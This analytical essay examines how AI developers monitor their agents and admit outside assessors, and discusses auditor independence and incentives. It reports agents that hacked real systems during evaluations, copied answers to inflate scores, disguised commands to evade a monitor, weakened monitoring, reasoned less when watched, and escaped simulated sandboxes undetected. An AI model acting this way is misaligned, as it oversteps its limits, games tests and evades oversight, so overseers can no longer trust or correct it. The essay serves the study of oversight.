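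An alarm also stops nothing unless someone acts on it. OpenAI's security tool raised one on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, but responders investigated it and let the test continue. The new rule about pausing may therefore matter as much as the new monitors. Under that rule, responders would have needed a reason to let the evaluation continue, rather than a reason to stop it, and the fact that it was a hacking test would hardly have proved the alarm false.

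### Why nobody was reading the evaluations

One explanation is that OpenAI monitored its agents where it benefited from doing so. Its coding agents work on the company's own software, and its training runs determine how good its products are. Once an evaluation has produced a score, nobody needs the agents' work. If an agent escapes, some of the damage falls on outsiders. OpenAI's monitoring coverage before July and its quick response to a broken server both fit this explanation.

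However, OpenAI also had a lot to gain from monitoring the evaluations, because cheating ruins a test just as it ruins training. OpenAI uses these scores to decide what safeguards a model needs, so a score inflated by copied answers could lead it to misjudge the danger. The agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems. If OpenAI chose what to monitor out of self-interest, it underestimated how much it had to gain, as the Mumbai mill owners did when they dismissed quality control.

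The other explanation is an oversight in a test where OpenAI had deliberately removed safeguards. It had a good reason to turn off the software that blocks hacking, because otherwise the test would have measured the blocker as well as the model. That reason does not apply to a monitor that only reads and raises alarms, which would have been more useful than usual with the blocks gone. But people setting up a test without safeguards may not distinguish the monitor from the blocker.

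Anthropic seems to have made that mistake with a different system. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, over eleven months, 133 million exchanges with Anthropic's contractors ran without the filters meant to catch help with biological weapons. The setting that stopped the filters from blocking conversations also stopped them from marking suspicious ones for review. Anthropic had nothing obvious to gain from losing those marks, so this was much more likely a mistake than a deliberate choice.

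For OpenAI, the first explanation looks somewhat stronger. OpenAI says its monitoring effort had favoured coding over research in general, and after the incident it had to extend monitoring to every evaluation in which a capable model uses tools. The gap was therefore probably wider than ExploitGym, whereas the deliberate removal of safeguards would explain only a failure to monitor the hacking tests. OpenAI may have started with the work it says it thought most dangerous and not yet reached the rest, so the gap need not mean that it disregarded strangers. OpenAI wrote all of this after the incident, and its account does not show what managers had weighed beforehand.

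### The new rules and their price

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August it concluded that its next model, Astra, might be able to carry out the most serious kinds of cyberattack. It then extended the requirement to all use of Astra with tools. It is also writing clearer rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

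Monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the agents it covers, though OpenAI says the figure varies a lot between types of work. Experts told Fortune (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026) that the computing used to investigate the incident probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. At that rate, the same money would pay to monitor agents that cost $20 million to $75 million to run. OpenAI has not said what the July evaluations cost, but if they cost less than that, monitoring them would have been cheaper than investigating afterwards.

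The delays probably cost much more. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release while it tightened security and extended its monitoring. In late August, its largest planned run was still on hold. Some research had resumed under the new controls, and other work was waiting for upgrades. OpenAI mentions "great cost" but gives no figure.

Not all of this is attributable to monitoring, since the pause also gave engineers time to rebuild the sandboxes. The 30-minute rule causes similar but smaller delays whenever someone pauses an experiment over a false alarm. In the private-benefit model, such delays raise *C*.

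The law would have added little pressure on OpenAI in this case. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the European duty to report serious incidents may not cover the model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI never put it on the market. OpenAI set most of its new rules itself and can relax them.

### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind say about theirs

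Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists several ways the company monitors its internal use of AI, including automatic monitoring of its coding agent Claude Code and monitoring of pull requests, which are proposed changes to the company's software. The monitoring of Claude Code is "offline", so it examines the agent's work afterwards and can't interrupt it.

Google DeepMind tested a prototype monitor on a million internal coding tasks, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees*. Most of the events it flagged were not malicious. The agents had usually misunderstood an instruction or been too eager to finish the job, according to a company post quoted in Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself* (2026). Google DeepMind's alignment team says in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) that it has built monitors into agents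 that staff use and is still improving the monitors' coverage.

These descriptions are not enough to rank the companies. A million tasks could be most of Google's internal use or a small part of it, and a list of measures does not show how much activity each one covers. The OpenAI researcher thought other laboratories were doing worse in resources, coverage and capability, but was judging them from outside. OpenAI gave the most precise figure of the three in March, 99.9 per cent, but it described only coding. Readers who took it as a measure of OpenAI's monitoring in general would have been badly misled about the evaluations.

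OpenAI is probably not the only developer with a gap around its tests. Axios reported that in the weeks after the incident, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

### Rivals that don't pause

A developer that spends a fifth more on computing, or holds back its largest training run, may fall behind one that doesn't. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the August pause a positive sign and a possible guide for later cases. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) warns that market pressure will partly determine how long such efforts last.

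In February 2026, Anthropic weakened a similar commitment, its promise to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes. Monitoring is easier to sustain than a pause because much of its benefit goes to the developer that pays for it. Finding cheating in training, for example, is worth the money whatever competitors do. Competition most threatens the parts of monitoring that mainly slow the company down, such as pausing an important run over an alarm that is probably false.

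Staff changes may also affect how long OpenAI's rules last, as they did with factory routines in the Mumbai mills. By mid-August several senior people had left OpenAI, including its head of safety systems and its head of ethics. The rules may last longer than a factory routine because software does much of the monitoring, but people still decide when to pause.

### If the reasoning stops being useful

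Even a company that wants to read its agents' reasoning may lose the ability to do so. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., July 2025), written jointly by researchers from competing AI companies and from outside the industry, warned about this. It described readable reasoning as a valuable but fragile opportunity and recommended that developers consider how their decisions in building a model affect whether its reasoning stays readable. Like the chemical industry's early codes, the recommendation asked companies to think about a problem without setting a result they had to achieve.

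Training can make an agent's written reasoning less useful for monitoring. If a monitor notices an agent writing that it will copy the answer, and the developer lowers the agent's score for writing that, the agent may learn to copy the answer without mentioning it. OpenAI therefore has a policy against scoring the reasoning itself. This rules out the most direct use of what the monitor finds, so the developer has to repair the task or penalise the action instead, which takes more work.

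Developers have also found the policy hard to follow. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that graders had accidentally seen and scored the reasoning of several released models during parts of their training. It found the error with a new automated check and concluded that the grading had not made the models harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

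Anthropic has made similar errors more than once. One exposed about 8 per cent of the reasoning to the scoring process and affected three models before anyone noticed. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that the company should have changed its processes after an earlier, similar error. Neither company had anything to gain from these errors. The errors suggest that keeping reasoning readable takes continual checking, even for developers that want to do it.

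Reasoning can also become less informative simply because models improve. A model that can solve a problem without writing out the steps leaves no reasoning for a monitor to check. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how hard a mathematics problem each model could solve this way. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, says GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier model.

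OpenAI's own tests support this. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had described its models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor. It then asked Astra to alter its reasoning in particular ways, an ability a developer would not want a model to have. Astra complied in 60.9 per cent of cases where the reasoning was of moderate length, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. When OpenAI told Astra that it was being monitored, the model sometimes wrote much less. Some successful attacks in simulation contained no written reasoning.

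Astra also set off about half as many serious alarms as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI counts this as better behaviour, and it may well be, but a model could also set off fewer alarms because it reveals less in its reasoning. The count would be more convincing if people had checked a sample of Astra's actions without relying on what it wrote.

Monitors can rely on actions alone, but AISI's tests suggest that this is becoming less reliable too. The institute told models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched only what they did. Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, refused in 64 per cent of runs. When it did try in the weakest sandbox, it escaped without setting off an alarm 45 per cent of the time, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, it escaped undetected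 in about one in six of all its runs in the weakest one. AISI tested an early version of the model with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

AISI had forecast some of this. In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) used 25 expert interviews and other research to assess how overseeing AI might become harder. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful. When it explicitly instructed models to leave things out of their reasoning, they struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. It has no figure for how often models leave things out in normal use.

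A developer can slow the decline only by giving something up. For example, it might have to reject a design that lets a model do more of its thinking without writing it down, even if that design is faster or more capable. In a newspaper column, *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation*, Galetti (2026) worries that Astra has such a design and speculates that OpenAI might welcome it, because a company that can't see what its models are thinking has less to disclose.

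Unreadable reasoning would reduce the exposure that records create. But OpenAI published test results showing Astra's reasoning becoming less reliable, and it extended its monitoring in the same months. A company trying to avoid knowing about problems would be unlikely to do either. Competition more simply explains why a developer might accept such a design. A developer that rejects it bears the whole disadvantage, while everyone shares the benefit of safer models.

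If agents' reasoning became unreadable, companies would still have reasons to monitor them, since cheating would still spoil training and agents would still delete files. But monitoring would be more expensive or less effective. OpenAI's new detectors already inspect a model's internal activity as well as its text, and Google DeepMind says it is preparing for a time when it can't rely on the reasoning. Nobody has yet shown that such methods can replace reading an agent's plain statement of what it is about to do.

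### When monitoring gets in the way

Most of the behavior Google DeepMind's monitor flagged came from confused or overeager agents. Some of these alarms are still useful, because an overeager agent can delete a database. But researchers with a deadline will soon tire of pausing experiments over harmless mistakes, and may ask for a higher alarm threshold or an exemption for their own project. Staff at the intensive care unit in Jerusalem similarly turned against their hand-washing monitor when it kept making errors.

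A higher threshold might be the right response to too many false alarms, but it could also gradually return the company to its position on 27 June, when it had an alert and a plausible reason to carry on. To guard against this, the company could record every decision to continue after a serious alarm and check later whether it was right, so that it learns how much disruption its false alarms cause.

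Agents can treat monitoring as an obstacle too. OpenAI's coding agents sometimes disguised commands to get past a monitor, apparently because it kept them from finishing a task. The researcher who described these cases in March had seen no sign that the agents had any other goal. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its monitoring. Unlike most employees who resent a monitor, a coding agent may already have the access to change it without asking anyone.

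## Opening the monitoring to outsiders: promises, assessors and lawsuits

Outsiders learn about AI developers' monitoring of their own agents mostly from the developers, or from researchers the developers let in. A developer has little self-interested reason to share more, since its findings could help rivals and opposing lawyers. Even so, the leading developers have promised since 2023 to be more open, and several invited assessors in during 2026.

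### The promises of 2023

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, publish what the models could and could not do, and protect unreleased models' weights from theft.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect threats from its own staff. They gave a point only where they found enough evidence in the company's public documents up to the end of 2024, and they did not count leaks or press reports.

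The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the body through which OpenAI shares its findings on copying. At least one company earned full marks on six of the eight commitments. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

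The scores measure what companies disclosed, not what they did, so a low score is consistent with self-interest. A developer has a strong reason to guard its weights, which are its most valuable property, but it gains nothing from describing how it guards them, and the description might help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that security may explain some of the nondisclosure, and that only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything. They also point out that some signatories hardly develop models at all.

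We would therefore expect this low score both from companies that protect themselves well but tell outsiders little and from companies that neglect security, because neglect and secrecy both score zero.

High scores are also ambiguous, because a company that would have tested its models anyway gets the same credit as one that started because of its promise. The White House had set up no way to check whether the promises changed anything. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report on each commitment after about six months, partly to show whether it did.

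### What METR could see, and what it could say

METR's assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI went much further than a search of public documents. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it very hard to shut down.

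Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought, and shared unpublished information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company and asked which unpublished facts METR could disclose. It then wrote a public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. Some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its reports for approval.

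Any of the companies could withdraw without METR telling anyone, up until it approved the use of its unpublished information. Readers therefore can't know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. The companies could also remove or anonymise unpublished information about themselves, and METR mentioned these changes only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR says companies removed a number of interesting details that did not meet that standard.

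METR's work depends on good relationships with the companies, and it says this influenced both its offer of a silent exit and its reluctance to contest redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A reader commented under the post that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation".

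METR stands by its conclusions, which are unflattering to all four companies because they include that the companies' agents might go rogue. The lack of comparisons between companies seems a bigger loss than the missing details. Nuclear operators' grades are also confidential, but chief executives of other operators still put pressure on those that lag behind. Without comparisons, METR's report gives a weak company little reason to fear its customers or peers.

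A later exercise at OpenAI split the findings even more clearly between the company and the public. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring system. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not disclose on their own that it had done so. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

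This arrangement works well for a developer, because outside experts find its faults while the developer controls much of what the public learns. Outsiders also benefit when those faults are fixed, but they can't easily tell whether the developer has fixed them.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord. Each company committed to four layers of control, which The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length:

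1. Internal controls monitor models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether they break into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors and makes sure the company acts on them.

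The first two layers are largely what a careful developer would want for itself. The other two are more demanding because they bring in people who neither built nor run the system. But the findings go to the company's own board, and the passages quoted from the accord do not require the auditor to report to the government or publish anything.

The accord created no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord says that turning its commitments into law may eventually make sense.

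A company's public promise may still have some legal force. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could pursue a company that breaks its public promises. The FTC polices deceptive business practices, and a company that advertises controls it does not have may be deceiving its customers. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, vice chair of the task force, wants the government to be able to verify compliance and take enforcement action.

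The Cato article broadly welcomes the accord but asks who would decide in an enforcement case whether controls are "robust" and whether a good audit would protect a company from prosecution. It raises the concern that such vagueness leaves the government free to punish companies with little justification. It also asks what happens when a new developer has never signed. The chemical industry at least made its code a condition of joining the trade association.

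The original accord had no deadlines, but the White House announced some after a meeting on 3 December, as set out in Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place. It will also "aim", as quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), to have held a board committee meeting to review its compliance.

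These dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word. An outsider can check whether a company has hired an auditor much more easily than whether its controls are robust. However, as Stan observes, the auditor has no set date to finish. A company could meet the December deadline and wait years for a report.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In September, after Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. It said the agreements also supported its commitments under the accord.

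Most of the assessments concern alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The following terms come from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and from the company statements that the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
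| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including what its monitors missed | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers; will publish some findings |

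Depending on the project, OpenAI lets assessors see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring records. A company that only wanted good publicity could have offered much less. But the assessors work under restrictions that few employees face. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the assessors can read Slack, where OpenAI's staff talk to each other. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

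These limits matter because records can mislead without someone to explain them. Investigators of the Hugging Face incident needed to learn what OpenAI's managers knew when they restarted the tests, and no agent's chain of thought would have revealed that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help assessors find their blind spots.

Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from mistaken remarks by employees outside the relevant department. It also gives the company's lawyers a chance to consider each damaging fact before publication. Apollo's terms on redactions are better than those METR accepted in the summer. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove evidence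 because it is confidential, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the gaps affect its conclusions.

Critics see OpenAI's embedded assessments as a retreat. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI in many cases approves the individual assessors and chooses which staff they meet. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI in a separate dispute, but OpenAI and Apollo have themselves confirmed many of the limits. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that the industry has no standards for embedded assessments yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

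Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also said it had broken Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, had seen outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access and asked colleagues why they needed to after Altman's promise. According to thezvi, OpenAI had ostensibly dismissed the three for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. Fair or not, the dismissals may make other employees wary of talking to assessors.

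Within weeks, the two sides disagreed about the scope of the assessment. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI was limiting it to part of one model's training. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, replied that this was only the initial access and that Meinke had misrepresented it. Chen said assessors had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, transcripts, monitors and staff, and could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that neither side named a specific request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

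One of the claims Apollo is supposed to test is that models have not tried to undermine OpenAI during internal use, but records of one training run can't show that. Nightingale predicts that Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Readers would then at least know that OpenAI's claim remains unproven.

Even an assessor with an employee's access needs enough time and people to use it. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident spent six days at OpenAI in total. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was sometimes wrong or overconfident.

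### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic chose a very different kind of assessor in Accenture, a large consulting company. It announced on 18 September that Accenture would evaluate its models and safeguards from inside. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says embedded evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, so they can watch training, speak directly to staff and verify that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments.

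Accenture already had a large commercial interest in Anthropic's success. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group to sell Claude to other companies, and Anthropic (2025) said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. If Accenture found Claude unsafe, it would be criticising a product that its consultants recommend to clients.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter about what makes an evaluator independent. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes the letter's minimum conditions. AI developers should not own or govern an evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on its findings. Accenture fails the second condition.

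Anthropic pays Accenture directly for embedded evaluation because it considers the work urgent, but says that in the long run the money should come from a shared pool or from governments. It says embedded evaluators do not reduce its own responsibility for safety. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that the agreement is not exclusive, and that Anthropic was also talking to METR and other non-profit groups about evaluations those groups would fund themselves.

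Unlike small research groups, Accenture can supply many people, and losing one client would hurt it less than it would hurt a firm with only a few. But neither advantage addresses the conflict of interest. Non-profits face suspicion too. The Straits Times reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, is among those who doubt METR's independence because it has links to people who work for or invest in Anthropic. METR says that neither AI companies nor their executives fund it.

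### When factories stopped choosing their auditors

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to test how much it matters who chooses and pays an auditor. They published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The state required certain factories to have private auditors measure their pollution, and each factory chose and paid its own.

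The system had largely broken down. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. The auditors' readings bunched just below the limit. Factory owners wanted to pass, so an auditor who reported the truth could expect to lose the customer.

The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. For about half of them, chosen at random, the economists assigned auditors randomly, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other engineers to repeat a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate work.

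Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report a false pass. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more accurately under the new one, so the improvement did not come from the economists finding more honest people. The factories also reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

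The accord's signatories are hiring their own auditors, much as Gujarat's factories did before the reform. The experiment gives good reason to expect problems with this arrangement, and it supports Anthropic's stated preference for pooled funding. But the economists tested several changes together, so the results do not show how much pooled funding alone would achieve.

METR takes no money from AI companies, yet it says that its need for good relationships affected what it asked for and what it published. It depends on developers for access, which they can refuse to renew, much as an auditor in Gujarat depended on the factory for a fee. Changing who pays assessors would therefore leave much of the pressure in place unless someone other than the developer also decided what they may see.

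Some parts of Gujarat's reform would be hard to copy. An engineer can compare the smoke from a chimney with a numerical limit, but there is no such limit for judging whether a model is secretly working against its developer, so two competent assessors might honestly disagree. Gujarat also had enough auditors to assign them at random, whereas only a few organisations can assess frontier models. CNA notes that companies also worry that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. OpenAI, for example, would have reason to object if it were randomly assigned Accenture, which sells Claude.

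Some of the measurements might be easier to repeat in AI. Smoke disperses, so a second engineer has to take a new reading under slightly different conditions, whereas an agent's transcript stays the same if the developer keeps it. A second team could review a random sample of the transcripts that an assessor had cleared, without knowing the assessor's verdict. This would catch careless or biased reviewing, but it wouldn't reveal transcripts that the developer had never handed over.

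Truthful reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because they reached a regulator that could punish the worst factories. But under the accord, the board committee receives the auditor's findings, so an accurate report may change very little if the board would rather keep a model on sale.

### Would insurers check more carefully?

Laws could have the same problem as voluntary accords. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed private organisations to audit them and report to federal overseers. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme in which the state may approve up to five such organisations. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically still choose and pay their auditors under such schemes, and proposes compulsory liability insurance instead.

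An insurer has a direct reason to find out how risky its customer is, because it has to pay for the damage if it misses a danger, whereas an auditor may lose some reputation. Suppose a developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $2 billion of damage. An insurer that covered all of it would need to charge about $20 million a year, plus its own costs and profit. That premium would make part of *H*, the harm to outsiders, a cost to the developer. If better monitoring halved the risk, the premium could fall by $10 million a year, and the developer would gain by spending anything less than that on the monitoring.

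Insurance works less well when the harm exceeds what the policy and the developer can pay. With the same figures, if the policy paid at most $500 million and the developer could not afford the rest, halving the risk would save it only $2.5 million in premiums. An insurer also charges only for harm that a court would make its customer pay for. It has little reason to worry about a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt it too, or about victims who could never prove what happened to them.

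Insurers also need evidence to set a price. Motor insurers have millions of past accidents to learn from, while AI agents have caused few insured losses, and the models change every few months. Developers would have the same incentive as banks to make their measured risk look low. Unlike a bank supervisor, an insurer loses its own money if it accepts an estimate that is too low, although one competing for customers may still be lax until the first big claim.

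An insurer would probably have to hire specialists to inspect a developer's monitoring, perhaps the same organisations that assess developers now. Insurance would then change who hires the auditor, which is close to what worked in Gujarat. The insurer could also refuse cover to a developer that denied it access. Insurance seems promising for damage of an ordinary size, such as a break-in at another company, but is much weaker for the extreme risks that the accord's supporters also have in mind.

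### Eighty incidents and a lawsuit

Developers also report some incidents without waiting for an auditor. OpenAI has described cases in which its models caused trouble during tests by outside organisations, explaining the test conditions and the steps it took to contain the incidents. In one set of tests, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access. In another, the testing company Irregular meant to keep the agents offline but set up the environment wrongly.

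These disclosures by OpenAI probably revealed little that would have stayed secret, since other organisations already knew about the incidents and the British institute published its own account. The October disclosure about agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring is better evidence of candour, because outsiders would have had much more trouble discovering what those agents did.

California sued OpenAI in November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta said the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and accused the company of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro. No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, has defended its record in general terms, telling Axios that the company had acted on safety, not just talked about it, according to Infobae.

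The number 80 is hard to interpret because a company that monitors more of its agents will find more incidents, and one that keeps better records will leave more evidence of them. A rival with two known incidents could be much safer than OpenAI, or it could be monitoring less. The lawsuit will be fairer to OpenAI if it is decided on how serious the incidents were and what managers did about them, rather than on the total.

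Lawyers at other developers may nevertheless conclude that OpenAI gave the state too much material. If so, the suit increases *E*, the exposure that monitoring creates, and future incident reports will become rarer or vaguer. U.S. airlines also feared that their flight data would be used against them, and the FAA largely removed that fear by promising not to use the data for enforcement. AI developers have no comparable general protection for what they disclose voluntarily.

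The opposite argument is that promises mean little if breaking them has no consequences. There is little sign that the chemical makers' unenforced code reduced pollution, whereas American factories were more likely to report their own violations after an inspection. On this view, a lawsuit may make developers more candid, because they can no longer assume that incidents will stay hidden or broken promises will be forgotten.

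Both arguments can be right, because they concern different grounds for punishment. Penalising a developer for ignoring a danger gives it a reason to act on what its monitoring finds, but penalising it more heavily because it reported the danger gives it a reason not to monitor. California could punish inaction without discouraging monitoring by asking for smaller penalties where OpenAI reported dangers early, as the EPA does for polluters that report their own violations.

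Leniency would be most useful for incidents that nobody else could have found, such as an agent tampering with a monitor on OpenAI's own servers. It would be much less useful for the Hugging Face breach, which the victim had announced before OpenAI came forward.

Enforcement may also change what companies promise. The commitments of 2023 were often vague, as Wang and colleagues complained, and a company that expects to be held to its exact words has more reason to keep them vague. OpenAI's assessment agreements are far more detailed than Altman's pledge but offer less. If the FTC or a state starts holding companies to their safety promises, the next round may be easier to enforce but include fewer demanding promises.
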